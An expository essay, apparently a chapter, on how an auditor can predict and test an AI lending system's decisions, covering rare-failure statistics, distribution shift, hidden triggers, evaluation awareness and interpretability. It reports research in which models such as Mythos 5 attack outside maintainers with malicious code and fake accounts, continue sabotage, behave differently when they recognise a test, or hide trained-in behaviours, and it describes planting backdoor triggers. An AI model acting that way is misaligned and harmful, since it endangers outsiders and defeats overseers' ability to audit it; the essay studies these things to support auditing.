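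After an update she should fit the rule again, even if agreement hasn't dropped. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests whether open models can stand in for closed ones, found that two models can make matching predictions while relying on different features. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, found a related problem in fraud detectors, which are much simpler than language models. Explanations made for an old detector were still somewhat informative about its retrained successor, but they consistently fitted it less well than new explanations did. The old weights are therefore a reasonable first guess about a new version, but they don't replace an audit of it.

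When the auditor compares the old and new weights, she has to allow for error in both. If the weight on foreign-worker status rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, the difference has a standard error of 0.21. That is too little evidence to conclude that the new version discriminates, but it is a good reason to test more pairs of applications that differ only in this attribute.

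### Harms too rare to count

Some decisions are so harmful that even a few matter. Suppose the auditor reviews 3,000 independent cases and finds no violation. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is almost exactly 1 in 1,000. She can therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, after n cases with no event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications.

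A bank that decides 200,000 applications a year would commit 200 violations at a rate of 1 in 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by the number of queries, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in their expected failures. Real rates can also be far too low to detect reliably with 3,000 cases. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one model. An auditor who ran that model 3,000 times would have a 79% chance of seeing no failures. She would need 30,000 cases without a failure to lower the upper limit to 1 in 10,000.

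The cases must also be independent and resemble those the bank will receive. Thirty runs on each of 100 applications give 3,000 decisions but only 100 applicants. A system that recognises a test may also behave better during the test than in real use. The reviewers have to notice violations, too. If they miss half of them, finding none is compatible with a true violation rate of 2 in 1,000.

The formula also assumes that the auditor chose the number of cases in advance and checked the results once. If the bank makes an ineffective fix after each violation and starts a new series of 3,000 cases, a system with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 40% chance of producing at least one clean series in ten attempts. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit on the chance that the next case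 contains a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. This limit stays valid however often a developer checks it.

Li and colleagues tried their method on about 5,000 sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new type in the next session was below 10%, a far weaker assurance than most people would want for a serious harm. Using automatic labels, corrected with a sample of reliable ones, cut the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method can also allow for test cases that differ from real use, but only if the tester knows how much more or less common each kind of case is in the test than in real use.

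Because random sampling is so inefficient, researchers also direct their sampling towards likely failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift their sampling to unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in a failure, then estimate the failure's true probability. They use the model's internal activations to choose those answers, so the bank's auditor can't do the same from outside. But she can write more applications of the kinds that worry her, which makes a violation easier to find, although the share of violations in her sample no longer estimates the rate in normal use.

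High average agreement can hide a harmful exception even when the exception isn't especially rare. Suppose 1% of applicants live on disability benefits and the system rejects all of them, while the rule would approve 60%. A batch of 400 contains about four such applicants, who add only about two extra mismatches, far too few to notice against a standard deviation of 6.5. She would see the problem immediately if she thought to count this group separately, because among 100 such applicants the rule would match only 40 decisions, where she would expect about 88.

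A normal batch has only about 48 mismatches, and reading them is a good way for her to discover groups she hasn't thought of. But they show only where the system departs from its usual pattern. If the system marks down foreign workers in every decision, a rule fitted to those decisions does so too, and the two agree. That harm is visible in the rule's weight on foreign-worker status, not in the agreement rate.

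## Why a well-fitting rule can fail in new conditions

Counting mismatches shows that a rule has failed only after the system has made the decisions that the rule got wrong. The auditor wants to know beforehand whether her rule will still work when the bank takes on new kinds of customer or rewrites the prompt. Either change could cause a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which data was collected and those in which predictions are needed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind worked out how much past behaviour can reveal about decisions after such a shift.

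### A limit that more of the same data can't remove

The agent in their analysis ought to be easy to predict. It has a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what, and it always chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to that model. Its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the conditions where the observer has watched it. The observer has unlimited data and knows what the agent is trying to maximise, but can't see the world model. (Bellot and colleagues use "world model" for any mathematical description that tracks the agent's behaviour, so the network doesn't need to contain anything that looks like one.)

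In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Whether a treatment works depends partly on blood pressure and partly on characteristics nobody has measured. There are five equally common types of patient. Suppose every patient then starts taking a second drug that brings blood pressure to normal. The table shows which treatment works for each type before the change, and which works after it according to two possible world models.

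| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Works now | Works with the second drug, model 1 | Works with the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | B | B | B |
| 2 | High | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | High | A | B | A |
| 4 | Normal | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | High | Neither | B | A |

Both models are correct about the present, where B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so an AI with either model prescribes B. They also give the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already normal. Their predictions differ for the other types because nobody has seen those patients with normal blood pressure. Under model 1, B will work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, so the AI keeps prescribing B. Under model 2, A will work for 80% and B for 40%, so the AI switches to A. The observer can't tell from any record of the AI's past decisions which it will do.

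Under Theorem 1 in the paper, the observer can rule out the agent choosing A if and only if B's worst possible result after the change is better than A's best possible result. In the example, the results for types 1 and 4, which make up 40% of patients, still hold. B works for all of these patients and A works for half. The observer can't tell from the data how either treatment will work for the other 60%, so B could work for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and A for between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

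The answer would be different if more patients had had normal blood pressure from the start. In a simple case like this one, the observer can rule out A if

p · (b − a) > 1 − p

where p is the share of patients whose blood pressure was already normal, and b and a are the success rates of B and A among them. With b = 1 and a = 0.5, this holds once p is above two thirds. Predictions are therefore safest when the new conditions were already common in the old data.

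Bellot and colleagues also prove that the ranges narrow when the observer watches the agent in several environments that already include part of the change. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any decision.

Weaker assumptions about the agent widen the ranges. In the example, B's success rate after the change could be up to 40 percentage points below A's. This maximum gap grows to 55 points if the AI's beliefs are only roughly correct, and to 64 if the AI instead maximises its own measure of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that the official measure counts as healthy.

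This is a worst-case result. It shows that the agent would choose A under some world model and B under another, but not how likely each model is. Someone who knows medicine might have good reasons to expect one model over the other.

### Does the limit apply to a weighted sum?

The theorem's limit also applies to a weighted sum of cues, even though the sum doesn't describe a world model and gives a definite prediction for any application. The theorem holds even when the observer can assume that the system has a consistent goal and accurate beliefs. Without those assumptions, more kinds of system fit the same past decisions, so the observer can rule out even less. The weighted sum gives definite predictions because the observer assumes that its weights stay the same in the new conditions, which the old decisions can't confirm.

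In one respect the auditor is better off than the observer in the theorem, because a language model responds to its prompt. If the bank's customers change but the prompt and the range of values on the form don't, an unchanged system will approve each form with the same probability as before. The theorem's problem arises when the agent knows that something is different, as the AI in the example knows about the second drug. For a language model, that knowledge usually comes from new text in the prompt, which the auditor can often write and test herself. The problem remains when she doesn't know what will be new or can't reproduce it.

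The same paper proves that past behaviour can't show how an agent believes a person would have fared if, for example, their sex had been different. This doesn't undermine the auditor's matched applications, because they test whether the decision changes when the sex on the form changes, which she can observe directly.

### Cues that never varied

Suppose every test application asked for $10,000, and the fitted rule gives a typical applicant log-odds of approval of 1, which is a 73% chance. The test decisions fit a system that ignores the loan amount just as well as one that starts from log-odds of 3 and subtracts 0.2 for every $1,000 requested, since 3 − 2 = 1. If the bank starts to offer $50,000 loans, the first system will still approve the typical applicant for one 73% of the time, while the second will do so only about 0.1% of the time, because its log-odds fall to 3 − 10 = −7.

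A test can also hold a cue at a value that prevents the decision the auditor is worried about. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found a likely case while studying a serious incident. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how often they would attack outsiders in this way. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

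A rule fitted to these runs would predict that neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 will attack outsiders. But their written reasoning suggests that they held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might attack if there were fewer of them. This evidence is only suggestive, since stated reasons can be wrong and some of the transcripts were hard to classify. Rerunning the challenges without the obstacles would test the prediction directly and require only more behavioural data.

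The bank's auditor can vary the loan amount just as easily, once she thinks of it. For cues she hasn't thought of, she can have software compare each incoming application with the ones she tested and send any with an untested value to a person. This doesn't require any extra decisions from the system, but someone has to keep a good record of what the tests covered. It also works only for things the software can recognise as new.

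### Hidden triggers

A trigger is a feature that almost never appears in the input but completely changes the decision when it does. An attacker can plant one by inserting examples into the training data that teach the system, for instance, to approve any application containing a certain odd phrase. AISI reported in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

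Random testing is nearly useless against this, because if the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. An upper limit on the violation rate doesn't help much either, because it applies only to normal use, and an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every application.

An auditor with a rough idea of the trigger can still underestimate its effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a language model that produces a particular marker more often when the prompt presents the situation as a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed for real use had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model could still be under evaluation. An auditor who had tried only the statement about deployment would have concluded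 that the marker had little to do with tests.

The bank can block some triggers without finding them. It could reduce each application to numbers and fixed categories before passing it to the system, which would remove any odd phrases in the applicant's letter. This would also remove useful information, and an unusual combination of permitted values could still act as a trigger. Automatically rewording the letter would keep more of the information, and would probably disable triggers that depend on exact words but not those that depend on meaning.

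The auditor can check how well these precautions work by collecting more decisions, but she can't show from decisions alone that a system has no trigger. For that she would need to know how the company trained the system or examine its internal computations, and even then she might not be certain.

### A different prompt, tool or reasoning budget

One added instruction made Grok approve nearly all the German applicants, but AISI's study of the July incident shows that a large change to the prompt can have no effect. During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested whether evidence that these people were real would stop the model.

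Researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model receives partway through a long task, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nobody was harmed. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. In policy-capturing terms, an explicit prohibition had a large weight, while evidence of harm to a real person had a weight that was zero or too small to change the choice.

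The researchers also asked the model about the situation in separate runs. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. A rule fitted to those answers would have predicted that the attacks would stop. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had answered that doing so would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

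An auditor should therefore test a system in the form the bank uses. If the system can send out approvals with a software tool, its answers to "Would you approve this applicant?" are weak evidence about when it will send an approval.

Earlier events in a task can also affect what a model does. When AISI gave models a prompt history in which sabotage had already begun, Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. Similarly, the 100 simulated challenges all began with a description of failed attempts, so the 60% attack rate for Mythos 5 applies to that situation. In AISI's original test, the model took unsanctioned actions of any kind in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

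A rule can also fail when the limit on computation changes. AISI has found that raising this limit for AI agents changes how capable they appear to be. A rule fitted under a low limit may describe what the system couldn't do within that limit, so a bank that raises it may get quite different decisions.

All these changes are easy to test before the bank adopts them. Three prompts, two sets of tools and three reasoning limits make 18 combinations, so testing 200 applications in each would take 3,600 decisions. The auditor can then add the settings to the regression as extra cues. She should also include interactions between the settings and the main cues, because a new prompt can change the weights as well as the approval rate. She needs only behavioural data and advance notice of the bank's changes.

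### Systems that recognise a test

Repeating the items under new settings doesn't help if the system recognises every repetition as a test and decides differently in real use.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked 12 language models which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

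Part of this may be recognition of style. In a separate comparison using only records from real use, the identity of the model that had written a record explained 11% of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would explain none. The 76% to 89% also comes from asking models directly, and they may notice less on their own. In the simulated cybersecurity challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time.

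Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, at rates of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. They also recognised the test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or only better at spotting tests.

Recognising that a scenario is artificial can make a model's behaviour worse as well as better. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, and in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked because it concluded that nobody could get hurt. That conclusion can be wrong, as in four cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into the systems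 of real organisations.

The kind of test a system suspects also affects its behaviour. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. When the model suspected a test of its abilities, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it suspected a test of its safety. They then inserted such suspicions into its reasoning where it had voiced none. Ten of the 11 inserted texts changed compliance in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the suspicion affects the decision.

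The resulting error in an audit can be large. Suppose the system breaks a lending rule in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 80% of the auditor's runs, she will measure a violation rate of 2%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real cases, the true rate is 9.5%. Counting only the runs with no mention of a test in the reasoning would give her the correct 10% for unsuspecting runs, but only if the system writes down every suspicion. Li and colleagues cite evidence that models without a reasoning stage mention tests less than 1% of the time, although they don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

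The best remedy that needs only behavioural data is to make the test look like real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up whose records the tested models couldn't reliably distinguish from those of real use. Another proposal is to have the tested model rewrite the last answer in a real conversation without seeing the original answer. But Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remain even after the tested model has replaced the last nine messages.

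The bank's case is easier because its system processes one application at a time, so there is no earlier conversation to imitate. The auditor could mix invented applications with real ones in the ordinary queue if the bank agrees and ensures that no invented applicant gets a loan.

The bank's auditor still couldn't confirm from outside that the system hadn't noticed it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model too often said it suspected a test. The evaluator would have had no such warning from a model that kept the same suspicions to itself. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed the activations related to test recognition, which changed how safely the model behaved. That method requires access to the model's internals,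 which the auditor didn't have.

### Errors that build up over many steps

Many AI systems now carry out long tasks in which each step depends on the ones before. If the steps were independent, a rule that predicts each step with 95% accuracy would have only a 36% chance of predicting all 20 steps of a task correctly. In a real task, a wrong prediction also gives the rule the wrong inputs for the next step.

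In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) studied this problem in groups of language-model agents. The main data were 9,455 published discussions. In each discussion, 32 agents, connected by a network of positive and negative relationships, agreed or disagreed with a statement over eight rounds. Itkin fitted logistic regressions to predict an agent's next opinion and scored them in two ways. For the one-step score, the regressions received the real opinions from the previous round. For the group forecast, they received only the opening opinions and generated all the later rounds from their own predictions.

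Rules that included the opinions of an agent's neighbours predicted single opinions better in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test, and improved the group forecast in 14. The table shows one of the exceptions, in which Llama-3.1-8B discussed subjective questions and the rule was tested on questions and networks that were not used to fit it. Log loss is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the opinions. The group error is the average distance between the predicted and actual mean opinion, on a scale from −1 (everyone disagrees) to 1 (everyone agrees). Lower values are better for both.

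| What the rule uses | Log loss for single opinions | Error of the group forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The same, plus the group's average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The same, plus the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Each addition improved the one-step predictions but made the group forecast worse. This case isn't typical, because Itkin chose it for its clear reversal. But it shows that an auditor can't use one-step accuracy to pick the best rule for long tasks.

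A likely explanation is that the rule's errors feed into its later predictions. Suppose the group's average opinion stays at 0.10, but the rule overestimates the majority's influence and multiplies the average by 1.1 each round. If it is given the real average every round, its prediction is off by only 0.01. If it has to use its own predictions instead, its forecast reaches 0.21 after eight rounds. A rule that ignores the other agents can't accumulate error this way because it doesn't use the average.

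One-step predictions would guarantee a good group forecast only if they were extremely accurate. With 32 agents and eight rounds, there are 256 predictions. To guarantee that the predicted average opinion is within 0.1 of the expected one, their log loss would have to be within about 0.00002 of the lowest possible value, according to a formula that Itkin gives. The differences in log loss between the rules in the table are about 2,000 times as large.

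The remedies need only behavioural data, but the data must include cases where the candidate rules make different predictions. In a further experiment with three-round discussions, the agents gave the same response throughout the training data in 9 of 23 combinations of model and question. In those combinations, all the candidate rules made identical predictions, as they did on the type 3 pairs of applicants.

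Data from the new conditions helped much more. For 20 new statements, Itkin compared rules fitted to earlier topics with rules fitted to a discussion of the new statement itself. With the rule that uses the group's average, group error fell from 0.547 to 0.223 for Gemma and from 0.281 to 0.210 for Qwen. The new fits used 96 opinions instead of 192, but they covered more rounds, which may account for some of the improvement.

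A system's behaviour can also drift during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the longer Mythos 5 had been working, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. A rule fitted to the early steps of a task may therefore fail on later ones, so the number of steps so far is worth including as a cue.

If the bank's system requests documents and checks income before it decides, the auditor should use her rule to simulate complete files and compare them with real ones. She could check, for example, how many applicants the system asks for more documents and how many get a loan. To predict what will happen to one file, she can enter the real outcome after each step and forecast only the next one, so that earlier mistakes don't carry over.

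## What mechanistic interpretability adds and what it costs

The formal limit on predicting an agent from its past behaviour applies to an observer who can't see inside the agent. If the bank ran a model with published weights on its own computers, the auditor could record the activations while the model read each application. She could look for things that decisions alone can't confirm, such as a hidden trigger or an unstated inference that the application is a test. But the activations for a single application are millions of unlabelled numbers, and she would have to find out which ones affect the decision.

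### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes a prompt in several dozen layers. Each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token, and a probe is usually a logistic regression on one such list. The auditor could take 1,000 letters from applicants, label each as describing a stable or an unstable job, and fit weights that predict the label from the activations. The statistics are the same as in policy capturing, but the inputs are activations instead of cues on a form.

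If the probe is accurate on new letters, the activations contain information about job stability. But the model might not use that information in its decision. A causal intervention tests this by changing the activations and recording what happens to the output.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used an interchange intervention, which copies part of the activations from one run of the model into another. In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. It could do this by checking the price against each limit and answering yes if the price passes both checks.

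Suppose the limits are $5 and $10. An item at $12 fails only the upper check and an item at $3 fails only the lower one, so the answer to both is no. A researcher runs the model on the $12 question, but replaces the activations that seem to hold the result of the upper check with those from the $3 question. If the model does make these two checks and the researcher has found the right activations, both checks now pass and the model answers yes, although both original answers were no.

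The replacement follows a formula:

new state = (I − QᵀQ) · state in the first run + QᵀQ · state in the second run

Q selects the part of the activations that holds the result of the check. If a state had only two numbers, (4, 9) in the first run and (7, 2) in the second, and the first number held the result, the swap would change the first run's state to (7, 9). A search adjusts Q until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible.

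An interchange intervention is the internal counterpart of editing one line on a loan application, but it takes much more preparation. Someone first has to propose an algorithm that the model might be following, whereas an auditor can change the income line without any theory of how the model uses income.

### Predicting errors in unfamiliar conditions

Huang and colleagues used such swaps to predict which answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, would be wrong after a change in conditions. For example, they replaced the dollar signs in the price questions with lira signs, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. Their method copies the result of a check from each lira question into several dollar questions that the model answers correctly. If the outputs match the two-check algorithm's predictions, the model probably did the check properly on the lira question,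 so its answer there is probably right.

Given one right and one wrong answer to lira questions, this method scored the right one higher 86% of the time. The probability the model assigned to its answer was higher for the right one 63% of the time. An ordinary probe, trained to recognise wrong answers to dollar questions, was correct 96% of the time on other dollar questions but only 63% on lira questions. It had probably learned features that accompany errors in dollar questions without causing them. A fitted rule can fail for the same reason after a distribution shift.

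The swapping method was the best predictor under eight of the ten changes tested, two in each of five tasks. It did worse than confidence on longer prompts in an instruction-following task (0.86 against 0.93 on the same measure). It also had no advantage on ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, probably because questions about law and algebra share a format but no known algorithm.

This is good evidence that causally relevant activations predict errors better than other activations do, but the comparison included only confidence scores and other probes, not rules fitted to visible features of the questions. The method also predicts whether an answer is correct, and many loan decisions have no correct answer. Finally, it needs the activations from the new question, so an auditor would have to run the bank's model on a new application and could then just read the decision.

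### One judgment from outside and inside

The lens model can accommodate both kinds of evidence. *Represented but misread* divides the judge's side of the lens into two steps. The AI model first turns the cues in a text into activations, then turns those activations into an answer. It can therefore fail because it never encodes a useful cue or because it encodes the cue but misreads it. With a human judge, researchers usually have to infer both steps from the judgments.

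The main experiment tested whether six small open models, before and after post-training, could tell if German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. A typical probe, given one human text and one AI text, identified the AI text in about 83% of chat pairs, 97% of newspaper pairs and over 99% of summary pairs. (These percentages are converted from d′, the paper's measure of sensitivity.) The models' own answers were often close to chance or worse. After post-training, Qwen3-8B gave the AI text the higher "AI" score in only about 24% of newspaper pairs.

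Because the result is below 50%, properties typical of AI text must have pushed this model towards answering "human". A general bias towards "human" can't explain the result, because it would lower the "AI" score of every text equally. This effect is hard to see in the one-word answers, since in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. In those conditions, an auditor could predict nearly all the answers with a rule that ignores the text, but she would need the answer probabilities to see that the model tended to score AI text as more human.

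With the probabilities, she could learn a lot without looking inside the model. The paper fitted a lens model to the chat messages using 34 text properties. G measures how well a model's weights match those that predict the truth, and for four of the post-trained models it was between −0.49 and −0.61. The models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the human ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies separated 89% of the chat pairs, more than the typical probe, so the text itself clearly contained the information needed to tell most of them apart.

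This also makes the probes' success less impressive. A probe on the average input embedding, which represents the tokens before the network processes them, separated about 85% of the chat pairs. The information was therefore available to the models, but the probes don't show that the models inferred who wrote the messages.

Only the activations could show where in the network the judgment changed. In Apertus 1.5 8B, the first stage of post-training lowered performance on the textbook summaries from about 62% of pairs to 49%. The paper reports the effects of swapping activations, halfway through the network, between the versions before and after this stage. Swapping them at the summary's tokens changed almost nothing, but swapping them at the question and answer cue after the summary raised the later version to 61% and lowered the earlier one to 38%. At that depth, the two versions differed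 mainly in how they used the text to answer and much less in how they represented it.

However, in the lower layers of Apertus, the activations at the summary's own tokens also carried part of the difference. The 38% is also worse than either version achieves alone, so a swap can create behaviour that neither original model has. This kind of experiment can locate a difference between two models, but it doesn't identify the computation that produced it.

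### A heuristic inside the network

The same paper found evidence of a heuristic inside the models. It gave them pairs of negated statements, one true (such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China") and one false. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models. But before post-training, Apertus gave the true statement the higher "true" score in only about 27% of pairs.

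A probe trained on simple positive statements suggests why. On the negated statements, it put about 84% of the pairs in the wrong order in Apertus and 82% in OLMo 2 7B, another of the models. The models' general truth signal seems to have tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After the first stage of post-training, the signal pointed in the right direction for these statements in both models.

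The paper didn't test whether individual answers followed this signal, so the heuristic is a plausible but unproven cause of the errors. An auditor could also have discovered the heuristic from the model's answers alone, using only four kinds of statement: matching and mismatched city-country pairs, each with and without "not".

### The closest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to have compared how well a fitted decision rule and an internal method predict the same decisions. *Represented but misread* comes fairly close in one analysis, which fine-tuned OLMo 2 on about 2,000 news texts correctly labelled "human" or "AI". The model then separated unseen news texts almost perfectly but ordered only about 34% of the chat pairs correctly, because features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats.

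The paper then predicts the fine-tuned model's score for each of the 300 chats using only what distinguishes human from AI news. A probe fitted to the original model's activations on news texts produced scores that correlated 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's. For classifiers fitted to word and character frequencies in the same texts, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.43. The fine-tuned model's judgments of news matched the labels almost perfectly, so fitting these classifiers to the labels was nearly the same as fitting them to the model's own decisions.

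Here, information from inside the model gave the better forecast after a distribution shift, but this is a single result from a small model that had just learned this judgment. The outside classifiers also used many word and character counts, and a rule with a few well-chosen cues might have predicted better after the shift. If the auditor could collect a modest sample of the model's decisions on chats, she could fit a new rule to them and might not need the activations.

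### Audits with and without internal access

Other studies compare the two kinds of access by how well they help an investigator discover a problem. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations.

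The most useful tools had another model write many varied prompts, for instance to make the target continue a text outside the usual chat format. They raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0% without reading activations. Five tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One of the five, which pushed activations towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have.

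Internal tools could still supply useful leads. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can label. With two of the tools that generate varied prompts, it succeeded in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often had relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it, so a more capable investigator might make better use of the internal tools.

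Activations may be more useful when a model refuses to answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to reveal a secret about gender while its activations contained strong signals for "female". The bank's auditor rarely faces this problem, because she can change the sex on an application and see whether the decision changes.

A cleaner comparison would keep the auditor and the flaw the same and vary only the auditor's access to the model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) partly follows this design. GPT-6 Astra looks for planted flaws in medical prediction models by choosing inputs and reading the outputs. In a secondary condition, it also gets the weights of two neural networks, but neither has a planted flaw, so this condition can't show whether the weights help to find one.

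Planted behaviours may also make internal tools look better than they would in ordinary use, because narrow training can leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used odd behaviour that had arisen without deliberate training. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change what the target model did. It always had the conversation, and in some conditions it could also call, up to five times, one of three tools that describe activations in words.

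None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for both target models and for predictors from three companies, even after another AI model spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature in the edit and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the relevant descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour. The lack of improvement is understandable if the cause of an ordinary decision is already visible in the prompt. For example, an auditor who knows that an application mentions a recent bankruptcy learns little from a tool that reports activations related to bankruptcy.

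The experiment let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would have been close to running the edit itself. The results are therefore evidence against these reading tools but provide little evidence about interchange interventions. The tools may also be more useful for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model silently recognised a test, but those questions usually have no known answer to check the tool against.

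### Training a second network to forecast the first

A third option is to give up readability and train another network to predict the target model. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, call such a network a Behavior Forecaster. It starts as a copy of the target and reads the prompt, written reasoning and answer from one run. One version forecasts how likely the target is to give the same answer again. Another forecasts how much removing each part of the prompt would reduce the chance of that answer. To get training data, the researchers ran the target ten times on every prompt and ten more times on each shortened prompt.

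With Qwen3.5-2B as the target, the forecaster's predictions of repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured rates, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same records. For the effect of removing parts of the prompt, the forecaster reached 0.65, GPT-5.4 0.42 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.52. Each forecast also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that the other two models used.

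The comparison favours the forecaster, because the readers had no training on this target's behaviour. Levy and colleagues didn't also test a short fitted rule, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy requires a large network. A few features, such as the length of the reasoning, might already predict whether the target will give the same answer again.

The forecaster also depends partly on access to the target's weights. When the researchers used the same architecture with random starting weights, the correlations for their main target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, fell from 0.72 to 0.53 for removed parts and from 0.57 to 0.48 for repeated answers. Leaving out the written reasoning lowered the correlation for repeated answers from 0.57 to 0.32 but barely changed it for removed parts (0.72 to 0.71).

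Forecasters can also perform poorly under new conditions. When one trained on factual claims and mathematical problems forecast repeated answers on logic problems, the correlation was only 0.005. It rose to 0.44 after at most about 600 further training steps on logic problems. Levy and colleagues did not test tasks that differ much more from the training data.

The bank could use such a forecaster to flag applications that the system might decide differently if it ran again, and a person could review those. The forecaster wouldn't show how heavily the system weighs income in general, because it has billions of parameters and no cue weights. The auditor would have to estimate the weights from its forecasts, much as she would from the system's own decisions.

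The four methods differ in what they can tell her and in what they require:

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Main cost | Coverage | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted rule | What will the system decide, given these cues? | Inputs and decisions | Hundreds or thousands of decisions | Cases similar to the tested ones, with coded cues | Compare with new decisions, or edit a cue |
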